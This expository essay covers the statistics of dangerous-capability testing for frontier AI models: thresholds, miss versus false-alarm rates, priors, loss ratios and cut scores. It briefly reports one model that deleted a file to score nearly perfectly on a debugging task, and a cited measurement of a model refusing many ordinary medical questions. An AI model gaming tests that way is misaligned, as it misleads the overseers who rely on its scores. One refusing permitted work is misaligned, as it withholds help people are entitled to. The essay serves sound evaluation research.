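# Weighing missed hazards against false alarms when testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities

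## What the test decides and the two ways it can be wrong

Companies that build the most capable AI models run dangerous capability evaluations, which test each new model for abilities that could help someone cause harm on a large scale, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. The developer uses the result to decide whether to release the model with ordinary protections or put stronger ones in place first. The test can be wrong in two ways. It can miss a dangerous ability that the model has, or it can raise a false alarm about a harmless model. The first mistake could contribute to many deaths, while the second mostly means lost money, time and useful work, so people who think about these tests usually want to guard harder against the first. This extra caution requires more test questions or leads to more false alarms, and working out how many is a statistical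 problem. Examiners who decide which human candidates pass have worked on a closely related problem for decades.

### Where a threshold comes from

A capability threshold is the level of a hazardous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, stricter safeguards follow.

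Developers could base the threshold on something other than capability, and a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the alternatives (*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A threshold based on training computation is easy to apply, but small models can turn out to be harmful and large ones benign. A threshold based on the estimated risk of harm, like aviation's limits on catastrophic failures per flight hour, would be more relevant, but AI has no comparable historical data from which to estimate that risk. Developers most often compromise by using capability, which the Forum concedes is an indirect proxy for risk.

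OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means beyond what that person could do with the tools available in 2021. Before OpenAI releases a High model to outsiders, it must have robust safeguards against misuse, and it must keep the model itself under tighter security. The framework was still in force on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI designated a model Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*). It may change soon, since Constantin (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

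The reasoning behind such a threshold starts with a severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A threat model then specifies who could cause that harm and how, which for the High level means non-state terrorists using known agents. The threat model also identifies an ability that these people lack and an AI model might supply. The threshold sets how much of that ability is too much. Testers use a score as a proxy for the ability, and the score determines the safeguards.

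In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a decision maker who must allow or refuse the deployment of an AI system. The decision maker is worried about software developers inside critical infrastructure who have no training in cyberattack. These developers can already program and already know the site, so a model that helped with either would add little. They lack the skill to move from one machine to the next inside the network while keeping the ability to run malicious code. Gekker and colleagues therefore set the threshold at a model whose code spreads through the network and does damage 10% of the time. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the general point in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint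 on somebody's path to harm.

The step from capability threshold to test score is the least well defined. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores it chooses in advance as possible signs that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then weighs the scores alongside other evidence. But the wording of the High level does not determine what the scores should be. AI Lab Watch's commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it is unclear whether the model would have to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Gekker and colleagues similarly hold that whether success on 5% of the tasks is dangerous depends on the threat model.

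The choice of task can also change the result. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. The same model could therefore fall on one side of the threshold in a test of written protocols and on the other in a test of bench work. Statistical methods can only calculate how often a given test will put a model on the wrong side of a given threshold, and can't fix a badly placed threshold or a test of the wrong skill.

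### Four outcomes

A developer flags a model by treating it as over the threshold and clears it by treating it as under. A model exactly at the threshold counts as over. The developer can make either decision about a model that is actually over or actually under, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The model is over the threshold | The model is under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | Correct: the model gets the safeguards it needs | False alarm (false positive), rate α: the model gets safeguards it does not need |
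| **Clear** | Miss (false negative), rate β: the model goes out without the safeguards it needs | Correct: the model goes out with ordinary protections |

Gekker and colleagues write that a miss can lead to decisions with significant risk, while a false alarm can put needless constraints on development or deployment and so restrict the benefit people get from the model. They add that people may lose trust in an evaluation that is too strict and then disregard it when a real risk emerges. Enough false alarms could therefore make a later miss more likely.

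Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the company's capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before external release. If the test fails to detect that a model has reached a critical level, the model skips that scrutiny, and monitoring after release becomes the main chance of catching the mistake. The loss ratio L, which compares the harm from a miss with the harm from a false alarm, determines how strongly the test should favor avoiding one error over the other.

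As a third option, OpenAI's advisory group can order a "deep dive", which could be expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside assessment. This provides more evidence but delays the decision. OpenAI must still eventually release the model with the stronger safeguards, release it without them, or not release it.

β is the chance that the test clears a model that is over the threshold, and α is the chance that it flags a model that is under it. The chance that a particular verdict is wrong also depends on how common over-threshold models are. OpenAI aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of over-threshold models that the test flags, or 1 − β. Precision is the share of flagged models that are over the threshold, so it too depends on how common such models are. Suppose that α and β are both 10% and that 10 models in every 100 are over the threshold.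 On average, the test flags 9 of those 10, but it also flags 9 of the 90 that are under the threshold. Half of all flags are then false alarms, even though the test is right 90% of the time about either kind of model.

Statistics textbooks call the two errors type I and type II, but these labels can mislead in this field because they depend on the analyst's starting assumption. A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis (the assumption that stands until the data overturn it) when it is true, and a type II error is failing to reject it when it is false. If the analyst assumes that the model is under the threshold, a false alarm is type I and a miss is type II. If the analyst cautiously assumes that the model is over the threshold, a miss is type I and a false alarm is type II. Two evaluators could therefore both promise a type I error rate of 5% and mean opposite things. "Miss" and "false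 alarm" keep their meaning whatever the starting assumption. Here α always refers to false alarms and β to misses, whereas many textbooks tie α to type I errors.

### Items and ability

An evaluation consists of items, each of them one scored question or task: why did this laboratory procedure fail, say, or a piece of software with a hidden flaw to exploit. The raw score is the share of items that the model solves. It reflects the items as much as the model, since an evaluator can raise any score by picking easier ones. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, developed item response theory to separate the two. In this theory each test-taker has an ability, written θ (theta), which nobody observes directly. Each item has a response curve, which gives the probability that a test-taker of ability θ will solve it. A common form is the two-parameter logistic:

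P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. With a = 1, a test-taker one unit below the item's difficulty solves it 27% of the time, and a test-taker one unit above solves it 73% of the time. With a = 2, the figures are 12% and 88%. Items with steeper curves separate weak test-takers from strong ones more clearly, so an evaluator needs fewer of them.

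The formula assumes that a single number captures everything about the test-taker that affects its chance of success, and that, once ability is fixed, success on one item has no bearing on success on the next. AI models can break both assumptions, and Gekker and colleagues collect cases that cast doubt on both. One model printed the contents of a file it had never opened and then used them to solve the challenge, evidently because the challenge was in its training data. Another was given a debugging task that rewarded output identical to a certain file. It deleted the file, printed nothing and got a nearly perfect score. Flaws like these inflate the estimate of ability and lead to false alarms. Other flaws have the opposite effect. Many evaluators cut off internet access for safety, but real attackers have it, so the test may understate what a model could do in their hands and lead to a miss.

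It is also hard to judge how difficult a task is for a model from how difficult it is for people. Some evaluators rate a hacking challenge by how long the first human team took to solve it. In some cryptography challenges, teams spend most of that time waiting for a computer to try every key, which has little to do with how hard the problem is.

### Deciding a side is a different task from measuring

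To set safeguards, a developer needs to classify the model as above or below the threshold. This differs from estimating the model's ability as precisely as possible, and a test can do one well and the other badly.

If a model solves a share P of n items, all with a = 1 and difficulty exactly at the threshold, the typical error of its ability estimate is roughly 1/√(nP(1 − P)). On a test of 100 such items, a model that solves 48 has an estimated ability 0.08 units below the threshold, with a typical error of 0.20. A model that solves 5 has an estimated ability 2.94 units below, with a typical error of 0.46. The second estimate is less than half as precise, but it is far enough below the threshold to settle the decision, while the first leaves it unclear which side of the threshold the model is on.

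Estimation and classification call for different tests. For estimation, the evaluator wants items spread over the whole range of ability that models might have. For classification, items near the threshold are the most useful, because an item is most informative about a test-taker who has an even chance of solving it. In practice developers want some of both. Gekker and colleagues recommend including items below the threshold to follow a model's progress towards it, and Google uses its evaluations to judge how close a model has come to a critical level, so that it can keep a safety buffer. Items far from the threshold help track this progress, but they add little when classifying a model close to it.

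### Ruling a hazard out and showing that it is present

An evaluator can try to show that a model has a dangerous ability or to rule it out, which means showing, to a stated standard, that the model is under the threshold. These aims call for different test items. A dangerous model, meaning one over the threshold, might solve a very hard item 10% of the time, and a weaker model 1% of the time. A success is then ten times as likely to come from the dangerous model, so one success is strong evidence of danger. A failure is almost worthless as evidence, because the two models fail 90% and 99% of the time. On an easy item, the dangerous model might succeed 95% of the time and the weaker one 60%. Here a success proves little, but a failure is eight times as likely to come from the weaker model. A developer whose model fails a test made up only of very hard items has therefore learned very little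 about whether the model is safe.

Ruling out a capability also takes stronger evidence. The easy items must test something the harm requires. Google's definition helps here because it sets each critical level at the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm, so a model that lacks one of them cannot cause the harm by that path. The items must also cover the ways a model might succeed, and Gekker and colleagues leave open how an evaluator could verify that failure on every challenge in a set means failure on others of the same type. Finally, the model must have performed as well as it can during testing. OpenAI treats whatever its testers draw out of a model as a lower bound on what users may later achieve, which is a sound basis for showing that a capability is present but makes it hard to rule one out. The 153-person laboratory trial has a related limit, since a result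 of "no significant effect" does not by itself exclude an effect large enough to worry about.

Developers have begun to encounter the difference between being unable to rule out a dangerous capability and showing that a model has it. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments more subjective than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and, after further evaluations, said that it did. One of Google's lower-tier levels concerns a model's ability to evade oversight. A model reaches that level when, without additional safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly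 undermine human control. An inconclusive test is therefore enough to flag the model, though the same result would clear it under a threshold that requires proof of the ability.

### A running example

Most of the calculations use one small example. An evaluator has a pool of equally difficult test items that all measure one hazardous ability. A model safely under the threshold solves 30% of them on average, and a model at the threshold solves 50%. Both rates are hypothetical and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. On the logistic curve, the items' difficulty equals the threshold ability, and with a = 1 the safe model's ability is 0.85 units below it. Models with abilities between these two are in the indifference region, where either decision is tolerable.

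Suppose the evaluator uses ten items and flags any model that solves five or more. The safe model solves three on average, but about 15% of the time it solves five or more by luck, causing a false alarm. The model at the threshold solves five on average, but about 38% of the time it solves four or fewer and the evaluator clears it. Setting the cut score at the threshold model's average, as seems natural, makes misses more than twice as frequent as false alarms.

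## Putting a price on each error

In the ten-item example, the evaluator misses a model at the threshold 38% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe one 15% of the time. Whether those rates are acceptable depends on how much worse each error makes the outcome. For a miss, that is the difference between what happens when the developer clears an over-threshold model and what would have happened if the developer had flagged it. For a false alarm, it is the difference between what happens when the developer flags a model under the threshold and what would have happened if the developer had cleared it. If the stronger safeguards don't fully work, a miss makes less difference, because flagging the model would have prevented only part of the harm.

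### What a miss costs

The largest consequence of a missed hazard is the harm that the model makes possible, and people outside the company bear most of it. The developer bears a share through lawsuits, lost customers and tighter regulation.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate this harm for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from a success. They do this with and without AI help, and the difference is the harm the model adds. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's count for 2024 is much lower, at $16.6 billion, but it covers only losses that victims reported.

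Anterola and colleagues apply the method to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. They calculate that the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of full public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. Full public access would therefore add about $67 billion in harm a year. They chose many of the inputs themselves and call them illustrative, so the $67 billion is only a worked example. They also tried the method on biological weapons but found too little evidence to produce a number.

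Estimates for the worst scenarios are far larger and even less certain. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the economic impact of an AI-driven confrontation between the United States and China at $5.5 trillion. For an AI that releases a virus and kills 25% to 35% of humanity, the estimate is $120 trillion. The second figure is based on a value of $50,000 per death, so using $500,000 instead would raise it tenfold.

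These figures are the cost of a catastrophe, but a miss only makes a catastrophe more likely, so the price of a miss is that cost multiplied by the chance that the catastrophe happens because the developer cleared the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses a database of past plots to show how often an attempt ends in disaster. Of 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 214 (55%) led to its use and 11 (3%) caused 100 or more casualties. Of 89 biological plots, 23 (26%) led to use. These historical shares may be too low for this purpose, since a model over the threshold would help plotters succeed.

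Some misses are also irreversible. If the developer hosts the model on its own computers, it can add safeguards after discovering a miss. But it cannot recall the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once it has published them or a thief has copied them. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety features, which is why Anterola and colleagues allow for open weights causing more harm than public access to a hosted model. A miss also makes theft more likely, because under policies such as OpenAI's, the developer tightens security around a model only when it flags that model. The loss ratio is therefore higher for a model whose weights the developer intends to publish.

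### What a false alarm costs

The most visible harm from a false alarm is delay or lost access. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the hazard, saying the demonstration had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

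The government was responding to a gap in the safeguards, not to a capability test, and Anthropic's account does not settle whether the order was a mistake. But wrongly flagging and withholding a model causes the same kinds of loss. The developer loses sales, and its customers lose a tool they were using or waiting for.

Releasing a flagged model with filters causes a different loss, because the filters also block legitimate work. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured how often Fable 5 refused ordinary medical questions. It refused 17.4% of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 20% of 1,000 questions about biomedical papers and 99.4% of 1,122 rare-disease cases. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% on any of the text tests. Difficulty does not explain the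 refusals on the licensing questions, since the other three models had all correctly answered 83% of those that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. The questions came from standard test sets, not from working clinicians, so the rates in a hospital could differ.

The amount of legitimate work a developer's filters block depends on how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of harmless biological sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins but only about a sixth as many harmless sequences. False alarms tend to affect specialists most. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early set of filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% from a much harder one.

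Safeguards also take staff time. Anthropic says that it, testers from two governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. That work provides protection if the model is over the threshold, but very little if the alarm was false. The last harm from a false alarm is the loss of trust that Gekker and colleagues warn about, which hurts the public later, when people ignore a correct warning.

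### From costs to a decision rule

Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, given everything the evaluator knows, including the test result. Count the cost of a false alarm as 1, so that a miss costs L. If the developer clears the model, the expected cost is pL. If the developer flags it, the expected cost is 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when

1 − p < pL, which rearranges to p > 1/(1 + L).

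If the two errors are equally bad, L is 1 and the developer should flag any model that is more likely than not to be over the threshold. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag any model with a probability above 1/101, or about 1%, of being over the threshold. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same rule in odds form, under which the developer may deploy the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are 1/L or lower.

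Medical statisticians use this rule to work out how a patient weighs two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1/(1 + 4) is 20%. Similarly, a developer that knowingly clears a model with a 5% chance of being over the threshold is treating a miss as at most 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

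### Why the same result can justify opposite decisions

A test result does not give p by itself. The evaluator also needs a prior, which is the probability that the model was over the threshold before anyone saw the result. When a model passes, Bayes' theorem updates the odds as follows:

odds after passing = prior odds × β/(1 − α)

If a test has a 5% error rate in both directions, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. With a prior of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and fall to 1 to 171, a probability of about 0.6%. That is under the 1% limit for L = 100, so the developer may clear the model. With a prior of 50%, the odds start at 1 to 1 and fall to 1 to 19, a probability of 5%, so the developer must flag the model even though it passed.

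In the second case the developer would flag the model whatever the result, so there was no reason to run the test. With L = 100, this test can change the decision only if the prior is between about 0.05% and 16%. Above 16%, a pass is not strong enough evidence to clear the model. Below 0.05%, even a failed test leaves the probability under 1%.

To clear a model that starts at even odds, the evaluator needs a pass that lowers the odds by a factor of 100. If α stays at 5%, β must fall to 0.95/100, or about 0.95%. That is less than a fifth of the original miss rate, and reaching it takes many more test items. If the prior is 10%, the odds need to fall only by a factor of about 11, which the original test achieves.

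The ten-item test falls far short of either standard. Its multiplier is 0.38/0.85, so a pass lowers the odds by only a little more than half. From a prior of 10%, a pass leaves a 4.7% chance that the model is over the threshold, almost five times the limit. (This treats every model as either the safe one or the one exactly at the threshold, and ignores those in between.)

A developer could base its prior on how close earlier models came to the threshold and how quickly they were improving. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, suggest a more formal approach using Bayesian networks, which they illustrate with a phishing example. These networks are diagrams of linked factors in which each factor's probability depends on those feeding into it, and an analyst can update the whole network as new evidence arrives. The researchers also find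 that current cyber thresholds are only weakly connected to evidence, so for now much of any prior would be expert judgment.

The prior probability that a model is over the threshold usually rises as models improve. Suppose a developer gave last year's model a 10% chance of being over the threshold and gives this year's a 50% chance. A test result that justified clearing last year's model may not justify clearing this year's, even if the test is just as accurate.

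### The miss rate and the false omission rate

The miss rate is the share of models over the threshold that the test clears. It is easy to confuse with the false omission rate, which is the share of cleared models that are over the threshold. The table applies the 5% test to 1,000 models at three priors.

| Prior | Models over the threshold | Of these, cleared | All models cleared | Miss rate | False omission rate |
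|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.5 | 941 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 860 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 500 | 5% | 5% |

The miss rate stays at 5% because it is calculated only from models over the threshold, however many there are. The false omission rate, which is the probability that a model that passes is dangerous, rises a hundredfold. A developer whose model has just passed needs to know this probability, so it is the number to compare with 1/(1 + L). A developer that reports only a 5% miss rate has not given the public this number.

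Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, study automated filters that must allow or block each input. They try to allow as many inputs as possible while directly limiting the false omission rate, which is the share of allowed inputs that are dangerous. Simpler ways of choosing the cut-off exceeded the limit in roughly half of the settings, while a method that tested each possible cut-off statistically on labelled examples exceeded it in 7.8%. In educational testing, Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection*, control a similar quantity, which is roughly the chance that a test-taker whom the examiners do not accuse did cheat.

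Messoudi and Mansar had hundreds of labelled examples for each task. Evaluators of frontier models have very few models known to be over a threshold, so they cannot measure the false omission rate the same way. They have to calculate it from the error rates and a prior, so a mistake in the prior directly affects the result.

### If nobody knows the loss ratio

Critics can fairly object that L is a guess. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that risk estimates for rare catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Developers do not always attempt such estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers, because its capability thresholds come with no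 probabilities. Medicine has the same difficulty. The breast radiotherapy paper *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

But a developer cannot avoid the question by leaving L unstated, because clearing a model at a known level of risk implies an upper limit on L. The developer also doesn't need an exact value. In the example with a 10% prior, the odds after a pass are 1 to 171, so clearing the model is right for any L below 171. With a 50% prior, it is right only for L below 19. People who disagree about whether a miss is 30 or 150 times as bad as a false alarm would still agree to clear the model in the first case and not to clear it in the second.

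Researchers in other fields therefore report results over a range of ratios. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* concentrates on ratios from about 2.3 to 19, on the grounds that a single value would hide how much the result depends on it. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donor kidneys, derives the same 1/(1 + L) rule and reports seven ratios from 0.1 to 9. For AI evaluations, a range might look like this:

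| Loss ratio | Flag above | Passed, prior 10% (0.6% left) | Passed, prior 50% (5% left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Clear | Clear |
| 100 | 1.0% | Clear | Flag |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Flag | Flag |

A developer can also start from the harm that society will tolerate, which removes the need to price a false alarm. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion figure to judge how far a developer must restrict access to a dangerous model. The same figure can be used to set the highest probability of being dangerous at which a model is still cleared. If full public access to an over-threshold model adds $67 billion of expected harm a year, the developer can keep expected harm under $1 billion a year by clearing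 only models whose probability of being over the threshold is below about 1.5%.

This limit depends on the estimate of total cybercrime. It rises to 7.5% at the low end, $100 billion a year, and falls to 0.75% at the high end, $1 trillion. The model with a 0.6% chance of being over the threshold passes across the whole range, but the model with a 5% chance passes only near the low end, so only the first decision is fairly secure. The law's $1 billion is also an imperfect yardstick, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, because it refers to a single incident and their estimates add up a year of attacks.

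### If the loss ratio is enormous

A second objection is that the rule becomes useless when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a false alarm costs $500 million and a miss costs the $120 trillion of the virus scenario, so L is 240,000. With a prior of 10% and α at 5%, the evaluator would need a miss rate of about 1 in 28,000 for a pass to clear the model. No realistic evaluation is that accurate, so the developer would flag every model. Messoudi and Mansar point out that a filter that always takes the cautious action is useless in practice, and the same is true of a capability test that every model fails.

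Part of the problem is that this calculation assumes clearing a dangerous model makes the catastrophe certain. If clearing the model raises the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, the expected cost of a miss is $12 billion. L falls to 24, and the developer should flag models with more than a 4% probability of being dangerous. The 1 in 10,000 is invented, and a real estimate would be hard to defend, but the developer needs one to calculate the cost of a miss from the cost of a catastrophe.

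The developer can also add a cheaper, intermediate safeguard that gives partial protection. Suppose it costs a tenth as much as the full set when the model is harmless, and prevents 80% of the harm when the model is dangerous. With L = 100, the developer gets the lowest expected cost by clearing the model below a probability of about 0.12%, using the intermediate safeguard between 0.12% and 4.3%, and using full safeguards above that. The model with a 0.6% chance of being over the threshold would now get the intermediate safeguard instead of none, and the one with a 5% chance would still get the full set.

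The Fable 5 dispute ended with a measure of this kind. Anthropic added a filter that detects the reported technique and sends the request to an older model, rather than keeping Fable 5 offline or retraining it. Anthropic claims the filter stops the technique in more than 99% of test cases, according to The Tech Portal. A narrow filter disrupts users much less than a shutdown, but it doesn't stop techniques that nobody has reported yet.

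Sometimes L is large because false alarms do little harm, and then flagging almost everything may be the right policy. If filters could block dangerous requests while refusing almost no legitimate ones, developers would lose little by putting them on every model. The refusal rates for Fable 5 suggest that the filters of mid-2026 were not yet that precise.

### Who should set the ratio

The most serious objection is that the developer receives the revenue from clearing a model, while other people suffer most of the harm from a miss. Suppose society's loss ratio is 100, and the developer bears the whole loss from a false alarm but only a tenth of the loss from a miss. The developer's private loss ratio is then 10, so it would flag only models with a probability above 9.1%. It would clear the model with a 5% chance of being over the threshold, although society's limit is 1%. The bias is smaller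 when customers share the loss from false alarms. If the developer bears half of that loss, its private ratio is 20 and it would just barely flag the same model.

Anterola and colleagues argue that competition adds to the pressure, because when one company adopts a weaker trigger for its safeguards, the others feel pushed to match it. Current law does little to stop this. SB-53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company whose framework tolerates many misses can comply with the law and still approve risky models.

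One remedy is for somebody else to choose L. Raman and colleagues recommend that developers, governments and other affected groups set thresholds together, and that they err on the side of safety when data are scarce. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They want independent auditors who can define the metrics and criteria instead of approving the ones a company has picked, and who are paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

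An outside body could have the opposite bias. People would blame a regulator for an attack that used a model it had cleared, but few would notice research that never happened because the regulator flagged a harmless model. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the Fable 5 order, arguing that companies would find it extremely difficult to release frontier models if every isolated way around a safeguard led to a withdrawal. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the harm it describes is real and belongs in the denominator of L.

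Whoever sets L must also have a say in the prior. Otherwise, a developer that has to accept a loss ratio of 100 can still clear the model in the example by claiming a prior of 10% when the evidence pointed to 50%.

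## Choosing error rates and lowering the cut score on a fixed-length test

A developer that is more worried about misses than false alarms can lower the cut score, which is the lowest score at which it flags a model. The cut score in the ten-item example is five. Lowering it flags more of the models at the threshold, but also more of the safe models that solve 30% of the items.

| Flag at | Miss rate (model at the threshold) | False alarm rate (safe model) |
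|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 38% | 15% |
| 4 of 10 | 17% | 35% |
| 3 of 10 | 5% | 62% |
| 2 of 10 | 1% | 85% |

None of these cut scores is much use, because ten items can't separate the two models well. Changing the cut score lowers one error rate only by raising the other. A longer test can lower both rates, and the evaluator can calculate the required length in advance. The formulas here are for a fixed-length test that can't be stopped early.

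### Placing the cut

If a model took many equivalent tests, its scores would scatter around an average. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between one score and that average. For a model that solves a share t of the items on average, on a test of n independent items,

standard error = √(t(1 − t)/n)

At the threshold, t is 50%, so the standard error is about 16 percentage points on ten items and 6.3 points on 63. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. On a short exam, luck can therefore affect who passes. Vrijhof, Mellenbergh and van den Brink calculate in *Assessing and Studying Utility Functions in Psychometric Decision Theory* that on a 12-item test with a pass mark of six, a student who knows half the material passes 61% of the time, and one who knows 30% passes 12% of the time.

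The evaluator begins by fixing β, the miss rate it will tolerate for a model exactly at the threshold. Such a model is the hardest dangerous one to catch, since models further over the threshold score higher and get past the test less often. The evaluator then looks up z, the number of standard errors below average that a bell-curve score falls with probability β. This is 1.28 for 10%, 1.64 for 5%, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. The cut goes that many standard errors below the score expected at the threshold:

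cut = t − z_β √(t(1 − t)/n)

The cut then determines the false alarm rate. If the safe model solves a share s of the items on average, α is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

(cut − s) / √(s(1 − s)/n)

An evaluator that wants to choose α as well has to change the length of the test. The gap between the two averages must have room for z_β standard errors below the threshold model's average and z_α standard errors above the safe model's. Solving for n gives

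n = [(z_α √(s(1 − s)) + z_β √(t(1 − t))) / (t − s)]²

The evaluator should set the cut score before the model takes the test, because once the results are in, everyone can see which cut score would produce the verdict they prefer. Gekker and colleagues argue that experts should agree on a threshold during the design phase, because disputes are much more troublesome after the results are known.

### What a lower miss rate costs

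With s at 30%, t at 50% and a 5% error rate for both missed hazards and false alarms, the formula gives 62.1, so the evaluator needs 63 items. The cut score is near 39.5%, or 24.9 items, so the evaluator flags any model that solves 25 or more.

Now suppose the developer wants to miss only 0.1% of models at the threshold but can't add more items. The cut score has to drop to 3.09 standard errors below 50%, which is about 30.5%. That is almost the same as the safe model's average score, so the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 46%.

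If the developer accepts a 10% false alarm rate along with the 0.1% miss rate, the formula gives 114 items and a cut score near 35.5%. The extra 51 items lower the false alarm rate from 46% to 10% without raising the miss rate. Lowering the miss rate therefore means accepting more false alarms or adding items.

These formulas treat scores as a smooth bell curve, whereas real scores are whole numbers of items. The binomial distribution gives the exact rates:

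| Target (miss / false alarm) | Items | Flag at | Exact miss rate | Exact false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 63 | 25 | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| 5% / 5%, strictly met | 67 | 27 | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% / whatever results | 63 | 20 | 0.11% | 43% |
| 0.1%, strictly met | 63 | 19 | 0.04% | 54% |
| 0.1% / 10% | 114 | 41 | 0.09% | 10% |

The approximation is good enough for planning, but it can underestimate the required test length by a few items. No cut score on a 63-item test keeps both error rates under 5%, and the shortest test that allows this has 67 items. On 63 items, when the cut is near the safe model's average score, changing it by one item changes the false alarm rate by about ten percentage points, so an evaluator should check the exact error rates before committing to a cut.

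Adding items brings diminishing returns when many examinees are close to the cut score. Thompson (2010), in *Advanced Methods of Designing Tests for Pass/Fail Decisions*, simulated 10,000 examinees on fixed-length tests and found that doubling the length from 100 to 200 items raised the share classified correctly only from 95.2% to 96.1%. Examinees very close to the cut score are hard to classify at any realistic length. The running example avoids this difficulty by using an indifference region.

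### Letting the loss ratio choose the miss rate

The 5% and 0.1% targets are conventional round numbers. A developer that has settled on a loss ratio L and a prior can instead calculate the cut score that minimizes expected loss, which is the lowest score at which the odds that the model is at the threshold reach 1/L. Each item the model solves multiplies those odds by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and each item it fails multiplies them by 0.5/0.7, or 0.71.

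On the 63-item test with L = 100, the results for two priors are:

| Prior | Flag at | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | 1.1% | 16% |
| 50% | 20 | 0.11% | 43% |

A 0.1% miss rate on this test is therefore a reasonable requirement for a developer that thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and starts at even odds, but it is too strict for one with a 10% prior, because the extra false alarms would do more harm than the avoided misses. As before, this assumes that every model is either the safe one or the one at the threshold.

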